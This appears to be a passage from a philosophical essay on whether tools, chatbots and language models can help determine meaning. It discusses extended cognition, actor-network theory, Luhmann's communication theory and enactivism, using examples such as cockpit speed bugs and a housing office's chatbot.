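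Wee's other examples show that anthropomorphism comes in degrees. People shout at their computers and admit afterwards that it was irrational. A Singaporean bank's chatbot introduces itself as "DBS digibot" beside a picture of a smiling screen, and customers know that it is a program. (Many simple chatbots choose a stored reply by matching keywords, while newer ones often compose their replies with a language model.) The echoborg, at the far end of the range, is a person who speaks aloud the words that an artificial intelligence supplies, so that hearers believe they are having an ordinary conversation.

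Suppose the chatbot and an echoborg both tell a customer to register before receiving a payment. The customer attributes an intention to the echoborg and perhaps none to the chatbot, but learns the same thing about registering from both. The attributed intention matters more when the words only suggest something. "You may want to check your balance first" could sound like a tactful warning from the echoborg but a stock phrase from the chatbot. Wee's approach therefore explains a good deal about what hearers think someone meant, but much less about what the words literally mean.

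### Getting it wrong

If hearers determine what an utterance means, it is hard to see how they could misunderstand it. A driver might read "Level 3, 24" on the sign and conclude that level 3 allows parking for 24 hours. That would be a mistake, and a theory of meaning should be able to explain why.

People who use car parks generally read these signs as counts of free spaces, and the first driver's reading doesn't match that pattern. This explains the mistake better than saying that the driver attributed an intention to something that has none. If attributing an intention were the mistake, a driver who pictured a helpful attendant behind the display would also have misunderstood it, even if she drove straight to level 3 and found a space. The better explanation also fits the lesson that Duranti draws from Wittgenstein, that other people must be able to check whether someone is following a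 rule. But it means that competent hearers in general determine the meaning, rather than the actual hearer, which is close to the reliance on a community that Putnam and Burge had already described.

Human speakers pose a problem for the hearer-first view, because a hearer's reading can match the shared pattern and still be a misunderstanding. In *The Anthropology of Intentions*, Duranti follows Walter Capps, a candidate for the US Congress, through several campaign stops on one day in November 1995, and discusses how Capps tried to control humour that he hadn't intended. His wording varied between stops, from "How do I know that?" in one town to "I think the reason we're gonna win" in another, and the audiences clearly helped to shape the speech. But the humour was unintended only because Capps had meant something else, so an account of what happened has to mention his intention as well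 as the audiences' laughter.

Wee argues that the willingness to treat something as human doesn't follow the line between people and machines, because people have often refused to count other people as fully human. This is true, and it is another good reason not to let that willingness determine what a speaker means. A person still means what they say when their hearers refuse to credit them with thoughts, and those hearers are failing to understand it.

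A speaker's intention can also settle what an utterance means when the words and the hearers cannot. Suppose an applicant has two forms at home. A clerk phones and says "Bring the form on Friday", and the applicant brings the wrong one. Either form fits the sentence and the office's usual practice, so the applicant has misunderstood only because the clerk meant the other one. If a program had generated the same sentence and sent it out unread, there might be no right reading. In that case the applicant wouldn't have misunderstood anybody, and the office would still have to decide which form it wanted.

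## Can tools be parts of a thinker or an agent?

When a housing office clerk phones to ask for a form, the clerk's own intention can settle which form is meant. But the clerk also relies on a case file, a checklist and a screen, and some researchers hold that such tools can be parts of a thinker or an agent. If they are right, a letter that no single person meant might still come from a larger thinker made up of people and equipment, and that thinker might be the speaker Grice's account requires.

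### Remembering a speed

An airliner's wings suit fast flight, so before landing the crew reshapes them in stages by extending panels called slats and flaps. Each shape has a minimum safe speed that varies with the aircraft's weight, and flying too slowly can make the aircraft stall and lose height. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins follows information about these speeds through the cockpit of an MD-80 airliner. He had watched more than 100 flights from various cockpits and never saw a crew fail to work out and set the speeds.

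About half an hour before landing, the pilot who isn't flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display and finds the card for that weight in a booklet. The card for 122,000 pounds gives a minimum speed of 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted, 177 with only the slats out, and a landing speed of 128. The pilot posts the card where both pilots can see it and reads the numbers aloud, and the other pilot reads them back. Each pilot then slides small markers, called "speed bugs", to those speeds around the edge of an airspeed dial. Ten or fifteen minutes later, as the aircraft slows and the needle nears a bug, the flying pilot calls out the next wing setting and the other moves the handle. Neither has to recall a number, because both can see that the needle is close to the marker.

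Hutchins concludes that the cockpit as a whole does the remembering. He rejects the usual description of the bugs as a memory aid, because they leave the pilots' memories unchanged and instead replace the job of remembering numbers with the easier job of judging a distance. By his definition, a system has a memory if it creates a representation, saves it and later uses it to organise what it does, which the cockpit clearly does. Anyone who thinks that remembering requires somebody who recalls will reject this definition. But Hutchins is still right that a complete theory of individual memory wouldn't explain how crews manage this task.

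The pilots still have one job that the equipment doesn't do. Nothing on the dial permanently connects the gap between two bugs with a wing setting, so the pilots have to make the connection as they look. A passenger could read the speeds off the same dial without knowing what the bugs were for.

### Otto's notebook

Hutchins studies a crew and its equipment as one system. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the bolder claim that an individual's mind can extend beyond the body. They began with the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit a gap. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, and not just to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers thought it arbitrary to count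 only the imagined turn as thinking. Their *parity principle* is that a process in the world is part of the cognitive process if it would count as cognitive were it in the head.

Clark and Chalmers then applied the principle to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition, recalls that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and sets off. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she consulted her memory. They argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

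Clark and Chalmers reject the view that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, because it adds a pointless step to every explanation of what he does. It would be like explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. But they don't think every source of information can hold a person's beliefs. The notebook can because Otto rarely acts without it when it is relevant, can consult it easily, and automatically trusts what he finds in it. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that a belief needs this.

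Clark and Chalmers go further than the externalism of Putnam and Burge. Oscar and Twin Oscar behave alike, and the liquid that makes their words differ in reference doesn't affect what they do next. But if a twin of Otto had written "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, he would walk to 51st Street. Because the notebook guides his action, Clark and Chalmers have a stronger reason to count it as part of the mind than Putnam had to count the liquid.

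### Connected to a mind, or part of one?

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, the philosophers Adams and Aizawa argue that something can be connected to a process, however closely, without being part of it. An electric oven depends on a power station from one second to the next, for example, but the power station is not part of the baking. Their paper opens with a joke in which Clark is asked why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and answers that it was coupled to the mathematician.

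Clark (2006) replied that nobody should expect the pencil to think. A single neuron doesn't think either, yet neurons are parts of thinkers. The issue is whether the pencil and the mathematician together form a system that thinks, and their close connection is meant to show that they belong to one system. This answers the joke but not the power station example, because we still need to know which connections produce a single thinker and which only supply it with something. Zed Adams and Maher take roughly this position in *Cognitive Spread*. They deny that the main argument for extended minds confuses connection with membership, but think the question behind the charge is a good one.

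In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, Fred Adams and Aizawa answer that their opponents neglect the "mark of the cognitive", meaning whatever distinguishes cognitive processes from all others. They propose, in part, that cognitive processes involve original content, which doesn't depend on anyone interpreting or agreeing on anything. The words "53rd Street" in Otto's notebook have borrowed content, because they are about a street only by virtue of how English speakers use them. On this view, Inga's memory is about the street without anyone having to interpret it.

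Clark replied that a system can contain original content without having it in every part, and that Otto's brain supplies plenty. He also argued that some borrowed content is already inside the head. Somebody who solves a logic puzzle by imagining two overlapping circles is using images that stand for groups of things only by convention, but the imagining is surely part of the thinking.

These replies are good if the question is where Otto's mind ends. They are much less useful for explaining meaning because, according to them, the notebook's content comes from elsewhere. The notebook could be part of Otto's mind without contributing anything to the fact that "street" means street.

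The rest of this dispute is about how similar a tool has to be to a brain. In *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, Piredda (2017) defends the extended mind against both of Adams and Aizawa's objections. According to Piredda, they accept that minds could extend in principle and deny only that ours do. In *The Write Kind of Memory*, Popple (2026) agrees with Clark and Chalmers that what a thing does matters more than where it is, but rejects their comparison between Otto and Inga. Popple points out that human memory reconstructs the past and helps to regulate what a person believes, whereas a notebook only keeps what Otto wrote.

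That difference is real, and it damages any argument that rests on parity. Wheeler describes such arguments as the first wave of work on extended cognition. Later defenders, including the philosopher John Sutton, put more emphasis on what tools do differently from brains. Hutchins's speed bugs fit that approach better than they fit parity. They are useful because, unlike a pilot's memory, they don't drift when somebody interrupts.

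### Thinking with a language model

Otto's notebook contains what he wrote in it, but a language model can produce a sentence that its user has never seen. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark (2025) nevertheless treats these systems as the latest in a long series of resources that people have built into their thinking. He cites research on expert Go players, whose moves became more original after a program had beaten the best humans. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that machines will make people stop thinking, but it doesn't show that the program was part of the players' minds. They made those moves in matches, without the program beside them, using what they had learned from it.

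Clark also argues that people must learn when to trust what such systems produce, which is hard to reconcile with the automatic trust that helped to make the notebook part of Otto's mind. The clerk with forty drafts to release uses the software for every letter, can open any draft in a second, and accepts whatever it contains. If constant use, easy access and automatic trust were enough for belief, the clerk would already believe all forty drafts before opening one. That seems wrong, probably because belief also requires having accepted the information in the past, a condition that Clark and Chalmers were unsure about. Otto had once accepted what was in his notebook, but the clerk has never considered whether any of these applications is complete. It was easy to treat this condition as optional for a notebook, but something like it seems necessary for software that composes its own sentences.

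Xabier Barandiaran and Marta Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and artificial intelligence*, think that the standard theories of extended cognition don't fit a tool that generates part of what a person is in the middle of creating. They call such work "midtended" because it falls between intending, which a person steers from within, and extending, which brings outside resources into the process. They treat the tool's suggestions as parts of the person's own intentional creative activity, and they classify cases partly by how finely the contributions of person and tool alternate. Exchanging complete remarks in a conversation is too coarse to count as midtended, and the activity of neurons is too fine.

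Their account works best for somebody who types "Your application", sees the software offer "is complete", and accepts, changes or deletes the words while still deciding what to write. On this account, that writer can plausibly claim to have meant the finished sentence. The clerk in the housing office, who receives whole letters and sends them on, has a much weaker claim. The more of the wording the software supplies at once, the less of it can belong to an intention the person was still forming.

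### The citizen and the gun

Clark and Chalmers start from a person and add things, but the sociologist and philosopher Bruno Latour refused to start from either. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* (Latour, 1999), he discusses two American slogans, "guns kill people" and the National Rifle Association's reply that people kill people. According to the first, the gun changes whoever holds it, while according to the second, it is a neutral tool that adds only speed. Latour thinks both slogans rest on the mistaken assumption that the person and the gun have fixed natures before the person picks up the gun.

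In Latour's own account, an angry man who only wants to injure somebody picks up a gun and now wants to kill. The gun changes too, from an object in a drawer to a weapon pointing at someone. Latour calls this drift of goals "translation". It produces an aim that neither the man nor the gun had before, and he attributes the shooting to a new "someone else", the citizen-gun. He concludes more generally that action belongs to associations of people and things. Flying requires airports, launch pads and ticket counters as well as planes, hence his remark that "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies." He calls anything that makes a difference to what happens an *actant*, whether or not it is human.

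The central idea of actor-network theory is that humans and things can be described in the same terms. This is a good way to account for how things get done. When a clerk uses drafting software and forty applicants receive the same sentence in one morning, it would be wrong to say that only the clerk did anything. Latour also observes that people easily stop noticing equipment that works. An overhead projector seems like a single thing, or like nothing at all, until it breaks down during a lecture and repairers open it up. An office that has used the same drafting software for a year may well have stopped noticing it too.

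But although the man and the gun share the action in Latour's example, they don't share the intention. The gun helps to explain why the man came to want to kill, but only the man wants to. He may lower his arm if somebody shouts that the victim is his brother, whereas the gun can't respond to that information. Latour says that things have goals too, "or functions, as engineers prefer to say", and "function" is the better word for what the gun has. A theory that explains meaning by what speakers intend must distinguish goals from functions, even if a theory of action can perhaps ignore the difference.

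### Who describes the scallops?

Describing people and things in the same terms also raises a problem of evidence. The standard example is *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (1986), by Latour's colleague Michel Callon, which examines a controversy over why scallops were becoming scarcer in St Brieuc Bay, in France. Marine biologists hoped to farm the scallops by getting their larvae to attach to collectors in the water. Callon makes no prior distinction between the natural and the social, so he describes the researchers as negotiating with the larvae much as they negotiated with the fishermen.

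Sociologists of science already had a symmetry rule, but it applied only to people's beliefs. Collins (2014), in *Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism*, illustrates it with the Catholic doctrine that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ. Under this rule, a sociologist explains both belief and disbelief by people's upbringing, and leaves open whether the bread really changes. The rule is a method for studying humans that leaves the bread itself out of the explanation, whereas Callon's rule includes the scallops.

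Harry Collins and Steven Yearley objected to this in 1992. They asked how a sociologist who writes that the larvae refused to attach themselves could know this. If the sociologist is relying on marine biologists, the study is an ordinary report of what some humans believed. If the sociologist claims to know it independently, that is a claim in marine biology, for which sociologists have no training. A method supposed to treat scientists as one party among others therefore ends up accepting their description of nature. Collins and Yearley made the same complaint about Latour's study of an automatic door closer, where the experts on what the device does are engineers.

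In *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, Latour and Callon (1992) answer the charge that they had brought back naturalism, the view that nature settles scientific disputes, and technical determinism, the view that machines shape society by themselves. They argue that Collins and Yearley allow only explanations by nature or by society, and so leave unexplained how people come to divide the world into those two. They want a vocabulary that doesn't assume this division.

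The defence justifies the vocabulary, but calling larvae "actors" doesn't show what they did. Somebody has to examine the larvae to find that out. Similarly, saying that a language model "took part" in writing a letter leaves open what it contributed. We can find out by changing one thing at a time, for instance by giving the same clerk and the same case file a different model and comparing the letters. This depends on technical expertise, as Collins and Yearley said it would. That dependence seems unobjectionable, provided that the expertise is used to decide what the machine did and not what it all meant.

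### Language as an assemblage

Language researchers took up these ideas through the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari's concept of an assemblage, a changing arrangement of people and things that acts together without a central controller. The literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles, in *Unthought* (2017), narrowed the concept to what she calls cognitive assemblages. One of her examples is the traffic control system in Los Angeles, where drivers, engineers, road sensors and the computers that adjust the signals all respond to one another.

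Unlike Latour, who treats every kind of thing alike, Hayles distinguishes cognitive things from the rest. On her view, living things and many technical systems are cognitive, but a landslide isn't, because it doesn't interpret anything, however large its effects. This is an improvement, since it separates the traffic computer from the tarmac. However, she defines cognition as interpreting information in contexts that connect it with meaning. This definition may identify which things deal with meaning, but it can't explain what meaning is, because it already relies on the idea.

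The applied linguist Alastair Pennycook brought assemblages into the study of conversation. With Emi Otsuji, he studied talk in Bangladeshi-run shops in Sydney and Tokyo, where the goods on sale, such as fish and phone cards, are part of what makes the exchanges work. A transcript of the words alone would miss much of what was going on. If a customer points into a freezer and says "that one", for example, the transcript would not show which fish the customer meant.

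In *Posthumanist World Englishes*, Wee extends the approach to whole languages. Linguists have usually tied a variety such as Singlish to a community of speakers. Wee points out that people elsewhere now pick up words and phrases from songs, films and streamed programmes without meeting anyone who uses them. He also criticises the linguist Bernard Spolsky for limiting the term "language management" to cases where the manager can be identified. Wee argues that a ministry of education is an abstraction covering many people and departments, and that their combined influence on how pupils speak may have no single source.

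This is persuasive about how languages change and spread. Nobody is in charge of English, so a description that assumed someone was would be wrong. It suits the housing office less well, because an office has managers who can withdraw a letter or replace the software. Whether an organisation can be responsible for its letters as a single agent is a separate question.

Wee also uses Latour's example of the gun, describing the new assemblage as "person + gun + intention to kill". He lists the intention separately, and it presumably came from the person. So even Wee, who is sympathetic to Latour's idea, uses the assemblage to explain what the person can now do, but takes for granted that somebody intends something.

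### Three ways to be directed at something

Another philosopher of technology, Peter-Paul Verbeek, tried in 2008 to distribute that last ingredient as well. He writes about intentionality, which in philosophy means the way a thought or perception is directed at something, and covers much more than intending to act. He distinguishes three ways technology can be involved in it.

In *mediated* intentionality, a person is directed at the world through a device, as when somebody reads the temperature from a thermometer without feeling the cold. In *hybrid* intentionality, the person and the device merge physically and perceive or act as a single new whole, as with an implant. In *composite* intentionality, the device has its own directedness in addition to the person's. Verbeek's example is the photographer Wouter Hooijmans, who takes pictures of landscapes by starlight with exposures lasting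 hours. The camera gathers light in a way that no eye can, and the viewer looks at what the camera has "seen".

The clerk who releases the letter is closest to the composite case, because the software selects from the case file by its own procedure and the clerk sees the file, if at all, as the draft presents it. But Verbeek's third category, composite intentionality, requires much less than a communicative intention. The camera is directed at the landscape only in that its film responds to some features of the landscape and not to others. It doesn't present the landscape to anybody as being a certain way, and it has no intention that a viewer recognise it as doing so.

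### From helping to think to helping to mean

Drawing on this work, a theory of meaning can allow for a speaker larger than one person. The housing office's plan to tell applicants the status of their files may be spread across a manager's decision, the software's instructions and the clerk's routine, with no one person having all of it in mind. If the intentions Grice requires of a speaker can belong to these people and the software together, the letter has a speaker even when the clerk hasn't read it.

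But something can help a speaker produce a message without helping to determine what it means. Suppose a pilot's sleeve knocks a speed bug from 177 to 187 knots. In Hutchins's terms, the cockpit now misremembers, because the bug's position determines which speed the system has stored. But this position is wrong only because the bug still represents the minimum speed with the slats out, as it would at any position. The crew's practice gives the bug that meaning, and the bug's position determines only the speed it indicates.

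A language model seems to play the same role in the letter as the bug. It determines whether the applicant reads "complete" or "incomplete", but not what either word means. The office's checklist helps to fix which files count as complete, but it doesn't draft anything, and it may not be part of anyone's thinking if nobody has looked at it for months. So showing that a tool helps to fix what words apply to doesn't show that it is part of a thinker, and the reverse doesn't follow either.

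Hutchins describes one detail that comes closer to joining them. On the final approach, a pilot has to report any difference of more than five knots from the target speed. An orange bug marks the target, and its base is about ten knots wide, so pilots only need to check whether the needle points at any part of it. The engineers chose that width for another reason and did not intend it to mean anything. But for pilots, a needle touching the bug has come to mean "close enough", so the bug's shape helped create a sign.

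Even here, it is the pilots who use the sign and who would discover that it had gone wrong. If the manufacturer quietly made the bug wider, some needles that touched it would be more than five knots off, and the crew would have to stop relying on it. Zed Adams and Maher build this into their condition for an extended mind, which requires the system as a whole to take responsibility for its semantic activity. In the cockpit, the pilots take that responsibility when they check the bugs against the card and against each other's dials. To get from "helps to think" to "helps to mean", one would need a case in which the equipment helps to settle what counts as a mistake for some reason other than people's agreement to go by it.

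## Is meaning made in the interaction rather than in the participants?

Theories of extended cognition add parts to the speaker but still start from a speaker. Another approach starts from the exchange and holds that meaning arises between participants rather than inside any one of them. Two traditions take this approach but disagree about whether machines can take part. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann described society as a system of communications, and some of his followers accept algorithms as partners in communication. The biologist Humberto Maturana described language as something living beings do together, and most of his followers exclude machines.

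The disagreement is odd because both traditions rely on the same concept. Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025), in *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, explain that Luhmann took *autopoiesis*, or self-making, from Maturana and his colleague Francisco Varela. A living cell is autopoietic because its chemical reactions produce the molecules that carry out those reactions. A car factory is *allopoietic* because it produces cars and relies on others to build and repair it. Luhmann extended the idea from living things to minds, which produce thoughts from earlier thoughts, and to society, which produces communications from earlier communications.

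### Why Luhmann puts minds outside society

For Luhmann, every communication joins three selections, or choices among alternatives. Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito (2021), in *Unlocking Luhmann*, illustrate them with someone who says that it is raining today:

1. *Information* is what she says, when she could have said something else.
2. *Utterance* is her saying it, perhaps to answer a question or to hint that she would like to stay at home.
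3. *Understanding* is another participant's grasp of the difference between the two.

Communication requires understanding. A man may learn from his rumbling stomach that he is hungry, but he doesn't hold his stomach responsible for telling him.

This resembles Grice's distinction between natural and nonnatural meaning, except that Grice required a real intention. Luhmann requires only that the recipient take something to be an utterance. In *Artificial Communication?*, Esposito (2017) holds that communication has taken place if a person waves away a fly and an onlooker takes the wave for a goodbye. She holds the same if a reader mistakes the poet Montale's shopping list for a poem and writes an article about it.

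Thoughts are not among the three selections. Suppose a committee member thinks a proposal is foolish but keeps quiet. Nobody can reply to the thought or record it in the minutes. If she says "That's foolish", the others can object or ask why, but they are responding to her remark, which may differ from what she thought. Luhmann concluded that communications connect only with other communications, and he placed minds in the *environment* of society, meaning outside it but able to affect it.

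According to Zönnchen and colleagues, Luhmann thought communication would be impossible without minds. Jesper Tække writes that for Luhmann, explaining society through individuals would be like explaining houses only by their bricks. The comparison is a little misleading, since bricks are parts of houses and Luhmann denied that people are parts of society. A game of chess is a better comparison, because it needs players but consists of their moves and doesn't include their nervousness.

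This is a good description of how conversations continue, but it doesn't explain what makes an interpretation correct. Because misunderstandings count as communication too, the definition doesn't settle whether the onlooker was right about the wave. The person can say "I was only chasing a fly", but that is another communication, and the onlooker may refuse to believe it.

### Esposito's artificial partners

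If communication doesn't consist of thoughts, perhaps one partner doesn't need to have any. Elena Esposito, a sociologist who works with Luhmann's theory, calls communication with such a partner *artificial communication*. In *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she says that her own article succeeds if readers use it to produce their own thoughts, which will inevitably differ from hers. She concludes that algorithms can also be communication partners, as long as people can use what the algorithms contribute to produce information relevant to themselves.

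The example doesn't show that one side can do without thoughts altogether. Esposito and her readers needn't have had the same thoughts, but she had some when she wrote the article, so she needs another argument for the stronger claim.

Esposito's 2017 article uses the concept of *double contingency*. Something is contingent if it could have been otherwise. In a conversation, each person's choices depend on the other's, and both know this. People learn the time from a watch but don't communicate with it, because all working watches show the same time and an unpredictable one is broken. Esposito therefore asks whether an algorithm can be unpredictable in a way that responds to its user, without being broken.

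Esposito considers some intermediate cases. Luhmann wrote, partly as a joke, that he communicated with his box of file cards. Over decades he had linked the cards so intricately that a query could turn up connections he had never stored there. Children also treat robotic toys as partners, but she thinks the unpredictability they find in the toys is their own, reflected back at them.

A learning algorithm is different, in Esposito's view, because it exposes its users to the unpredictability of other people. Her main example was Google's original ranking method, which ignored the content of web pages and counted the links to them, giving more weight to links from pages that many others linked to. The search results therefore combined the choices of many strangers, none of whom had intended those results. Esposito called this "virtual double contingency" and left open whether it should count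 as communication.

Esposito has since become more definite. In *Answer engines and other communication partners* (2026), she argues that people communicate *through* Google Search with the people who wrote the pages it finds, but *with* a language model, which often gives an answer that nobody had formulated before. Google Search, her main example in 2017, therefore no longer counts as a partner. The new distinction is better, because a search result leads to something that a person wrote. But novelty alone can't make something a partner, since a pocket calculator also gives answers that nobody has thought of. Esposito still needs contingency to exclude the calculator, and in 2017 she held that no algorithm can generate contingency independently.

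### Three selections in a chatbot's reply

Suppose the housing office puts a chatbot on its website. An applicant types, "Do I need to send anything else?" and gets the reply, "We still need a payslip from the last three months."

The information is easy to find. The reply mentions a payslip when it could have mentioned a bank statement or nothing, and the applicant didn't know a payslip was missing.

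Her understanding shows in what she types next. "But I sent one on Monday" responds to the information, while "Why did nobody tell me last week?" responds to the utterance, because she is complaining about when the office told her. Both responses treat the reply as something said to her.

The utterance is more difficult. If a clerk had written the reply, the applicant could have wondered why he was telling her this now. Esposito accepts that it makes no sense to ask what an algorithm intended, and even says that in such exchanges understanding is no longer oriented to the meaning of an utterance. This concedes a lot, because grasping the difference between information and utterance was supposed to distinguish communication from hearing one's stomach rumble. The example of the fly doesn't help, because the onlooker believed a person was saying goodbye, while the applicant knows she is typing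 to a program.

One solution is to treat the office as her partner. The office put the chatbot on the website to answer on its behalf, so "Why did nobody tell me last week?" is a fair complaint against the office. All three selections are then present, but the chatbot becomes the office's means of communicating. Zönnchen and colleagues are also more cautious than Esposito. They describe neural networks as allopoietic and say that technical systems typically don't themselves communicate, although they credit language models with a new form of "artificial meaning production".

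Luhmann's concept of understanding raises the opposite problem. Suppose the chatbot next replies, "I'm sorry, we should have told you sooner. The payslip you sent on Monday is too old." This responds to both the information and the complaint. Esposito notes that understanding, as Luhmann defines it, is social and isn't the same as what the receiver thinks. By that standard, this reply seems to show understanding as clearly as the applicant's messages did. So when Esposito writes that algorithms communicate without understanding, she must mean understanding in the ordinary, psychological sense.

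### Language as something living beings do

Maturana preferred the verb "languaging" to the noun "language". *How cyborgs transcend Maturana's concept of languaging* (Gahrn-Andersen and Prinz, 2021) discusses his description of languaging as second-order coordination. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs coordinate their steps by feeling each other's pull. When one calls "left a bit" and the other shifts her grip, they are also coordinating how they coordinate. On this view, "left" has meaning because of its part in this activity and many earlier ones like it, and nobody has to form a meaning privately before putting it into words.

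The linguist Stephen Cowley defines languaging more broadly, as activity in which wordings play a part. By his definition, the tone of the call and the weight of the sofa belong to the same event as the words. In *Languaging in an Enlanguaged World* (2022), Cowley and Gahrn-Andersen criticise a narrower interpretation of Maturana for leaving out how feeling and activity influence what people do. Their approach, the distributed language perspective, has much in common with Hutchins's study of the cockpit.

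In *Human languaging and large language models* (2026), the philosopher Rasmus Gahrn-Andersen applies Maturana's concept of languaging to machines. Languaging in this sense requires organisms that develop alongside one another and change through their contact. Gahrn-Andersen concludes that language models can't take part because they are allopoietic and have no such biological history. He describes people's use of them as "enlanguaged cognition", a broader notion. He argues that language models differ from traditional tools because people can hold a dialogue with them and use them for open-ended purposes in many situations, and that they actively shape how their users think.

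Using two concepts is sensible, because talking to a chatbot differs from both talking to a neighbour and using a hammer. But the argument from biology doesn't explain why something must produce its own molecules before it can mean anything by "payslip". Bacteria produce their own molecules but have no words, so self-production isn't sufficient. The best reason for thinking it necessary is that a living thing can fail to keep itself going, so events can be good or bad for it.

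### Something to lose

Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann develop this idea in *Large Models of What?* (2024). They belong to the *enactive* tradition, which treats thinking as something living beings do as they deal with their surroundings. They identify three features of human language that they think language models lack.

*Embodiment* means that people use language with their whole bodies, through gesture, tone and timing, and a text preserves only part of this. *Participation* means that people make meaning together, so an utterance is incomplete until others take it up. *Precariousness* means that the exchange can go wrong and that people, unlike the model, have something to lose when it does, as when a careless sentence ends a friendship.

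Birhane and McGann's main example is *algospeak*, the coded vocabulary that people use online to get past automated moderation. Someone discussing a friend's suicide may write "unalive" because the moderation system could remove a post containing "kill". The codes change as the moderation changes. Birhane and McGann take this to show that no collection of text can capture a language completely, because people keep remaking it in response to what they stand to lose.

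The example shows why people needed the word "unalive". It doesn't establish a limit on what machines can write, since a language model can explain the word and will suggest another substitute if asked.

Algospeak also has a participant with nothing at stake, the filter. "Unalive" would hardly have spread without software that removed posts, and users never agreed to the filter's rules. But somebody whose post the filter removes for containing "kill" hasn't misused the word, so this isn't the missing case in which equipment settles what counts as a mistake without people's agreement. The filter affects which wordings reach readers, while "unalive" refers to death because people use and understand it that way.

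On the enactive view, therefore, several living beings make meaning together, and the filter has no part in making it. Luhmann would agree that a speaker can't complete an utterance alone. But the enactive view also requires those who take it up to be beings for whom the exchange can go well or badly.

### Is one living side enough?

The two traditions can agree on almost every fact about the applicant and the chatbot, including that she thinks, wants a flat, and will suffer if the payslip doesn't arrive. Birhane and McGann don't deny that a person using a language model is still a linguistic agent. The traditions disagree about whether one such participant is enough to make the exchange communication. Esposito thinks it can be, if the person gets relevant information from a reply that responds to what she asked. Birhane and McGann think genuine participation needs someone on the other side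 as well.

This dispute is partly about the word "understanding". In Luhmann's theory, understanding is a step in communication that becomes visible in the next contribution. For the enactivists, it is a living being's grasp of a situation that matters to it. The applicant understands the reply in both senses, but the chatbot could understand her only in Luhmann's.

Some enactivists want to count machines as sense-makers too. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that language models have overcome the problem of common-sense knowledge in practice, which makes it harder to keep calling them mindless. It proposes that they are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker whose embodiment depends on technology.

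Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, explain the same competence differently. They asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, a survey question about strange experiences during the Covid pandemic. Its answer described anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus, and readers could easily identify with it although nobody had had those experiences. Durt and colleagues argue that a model can rearrange the patterns of human language use into text that makes new sense to people, who fill in the missing context as they read. Newer models have overcome many of the failures listed in the paper, but its explanation doesn't depend on them.

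*Sense-Making Reconsidered* is right that a lack of common sense is no longer a good reason to exclude machines. But precariousness is different from competence, since a system could answer every question about housing law correctly and still have nothing to lose.

Whether a participant needs to have something at stake in an exchange depends on what we want to explain. Suppose a clerk on his last day at work no longer cares about any applicant and types, "We still need a payslip." The sentence has the same literal content as it would if he cared. An enactivist can reply that he is still a living being who learned those words in exchanges that mattered to him. But then the literal content depends on how he learned the words, and he doesn't need to have anything at stake in this exchange.

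It matters more for commitments. When a clerk apologises for a late request, he may have to put something right, whereas a chatbot that says "I'm sorry" has nothing to lose. The office does, for example if the applicant appeals. *Beyond Epistemia* (Cabitza and Colombo, 2026) argues that we should study the whole practice in which people prompt a model and then interpret, check and use what it produces. The model automates one phase of writing, while understanding and responsibility remain with the people and institutions involved. This account fits the housing office better than treating the chatbot as a full partner or saying that the applicant is talking to nobody.

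### Reading the dead

In most written communication, the author and reader don't respond to each other, and the author may be dead. Deutschmann (2014) explains that in Luhmann's theory, literary communication is the connection a text makes between author and reader, not the text itself, and it takes place only when somebody receives the text. A novel that nobody opens for a century communicates nothing until somebody reads it again.

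Researchers in Bielefeld are publishing Luhmann's file cards, and Esposito says that their readers communicate with Luhmann *through* the box, although Luhmann had communicated *with* it. He died in 1998, so he can't adjust to anything these readers do. They know he could have written something else, but he never knew what they would ask. If this is communication, then communication doesn't require two partners to be responding to each other at the time. That helps Esposito's argument, since it makes a chatbot's shortcomings as a partner look less unusual. But it also weakens double contingency as a test, because the chatbot, unlike Luhmann, responds to its user.

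Dead authors are harder for the enactivists to account for, because they have no living body and can't correct a misunderstanding. Birhane and McGann could say that the author had something at stake when writing, and that a reader can still take up the utterance and complete it. Cowley's definition makes the second answer easier to defend, since reading is itself an activity in which wordings play a part. Both answers are reasonable, but they accept a participant's past life as a substitute for present participation.

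A more serious problem comes from texts that nobody could read. More than three thousand years ago, scribes in Crete and mainland Greece used the Linear B script, mostly to keep lists of goods, animals and people. Knowledge of the script was later lost, and nobody could read the tablets until Michael Ventris deciphered them in 1952. He had long suspected that their language was related to Etruscan, but it turned out to be Greek. If modern readers had made the tablets' meaning by interacting with them, Ventris couldn't have been wrong in this way. The tablets' meaning depended on how the scribes and their contemporaries had used the signs. Even if meaning comes from interaction, then, the interactions that fix a text's literal content can end long before someone reads it.

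### When no human reads the messages

Suppose the housing office's software queries an employer's software to check whether an applicant still has a job. The reply is "Contract ended 31 March." The contract is still running, but the office's software closes the file, and nobody reads the exchange.

Luhmann left open whether work with computers could count as communication, because he was unsure whether there was double contingency on both sides. Esposito's conditions seem to exclude the two programs. She holds that communication needs participants who think, and that layers of rock inform society only once a geologist writes or talks about them. But unlike a layer of rock, the reply about the contract can be false, and it is false whether or not anybody reads it. Esposito also remarks that social understanding concerns the meaning available to any *possible* participant, which helps explain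 how an unread reply can have a meaning. An English speaker who opened the log would know what the reply meant, but only because the words already have a meaning in English.

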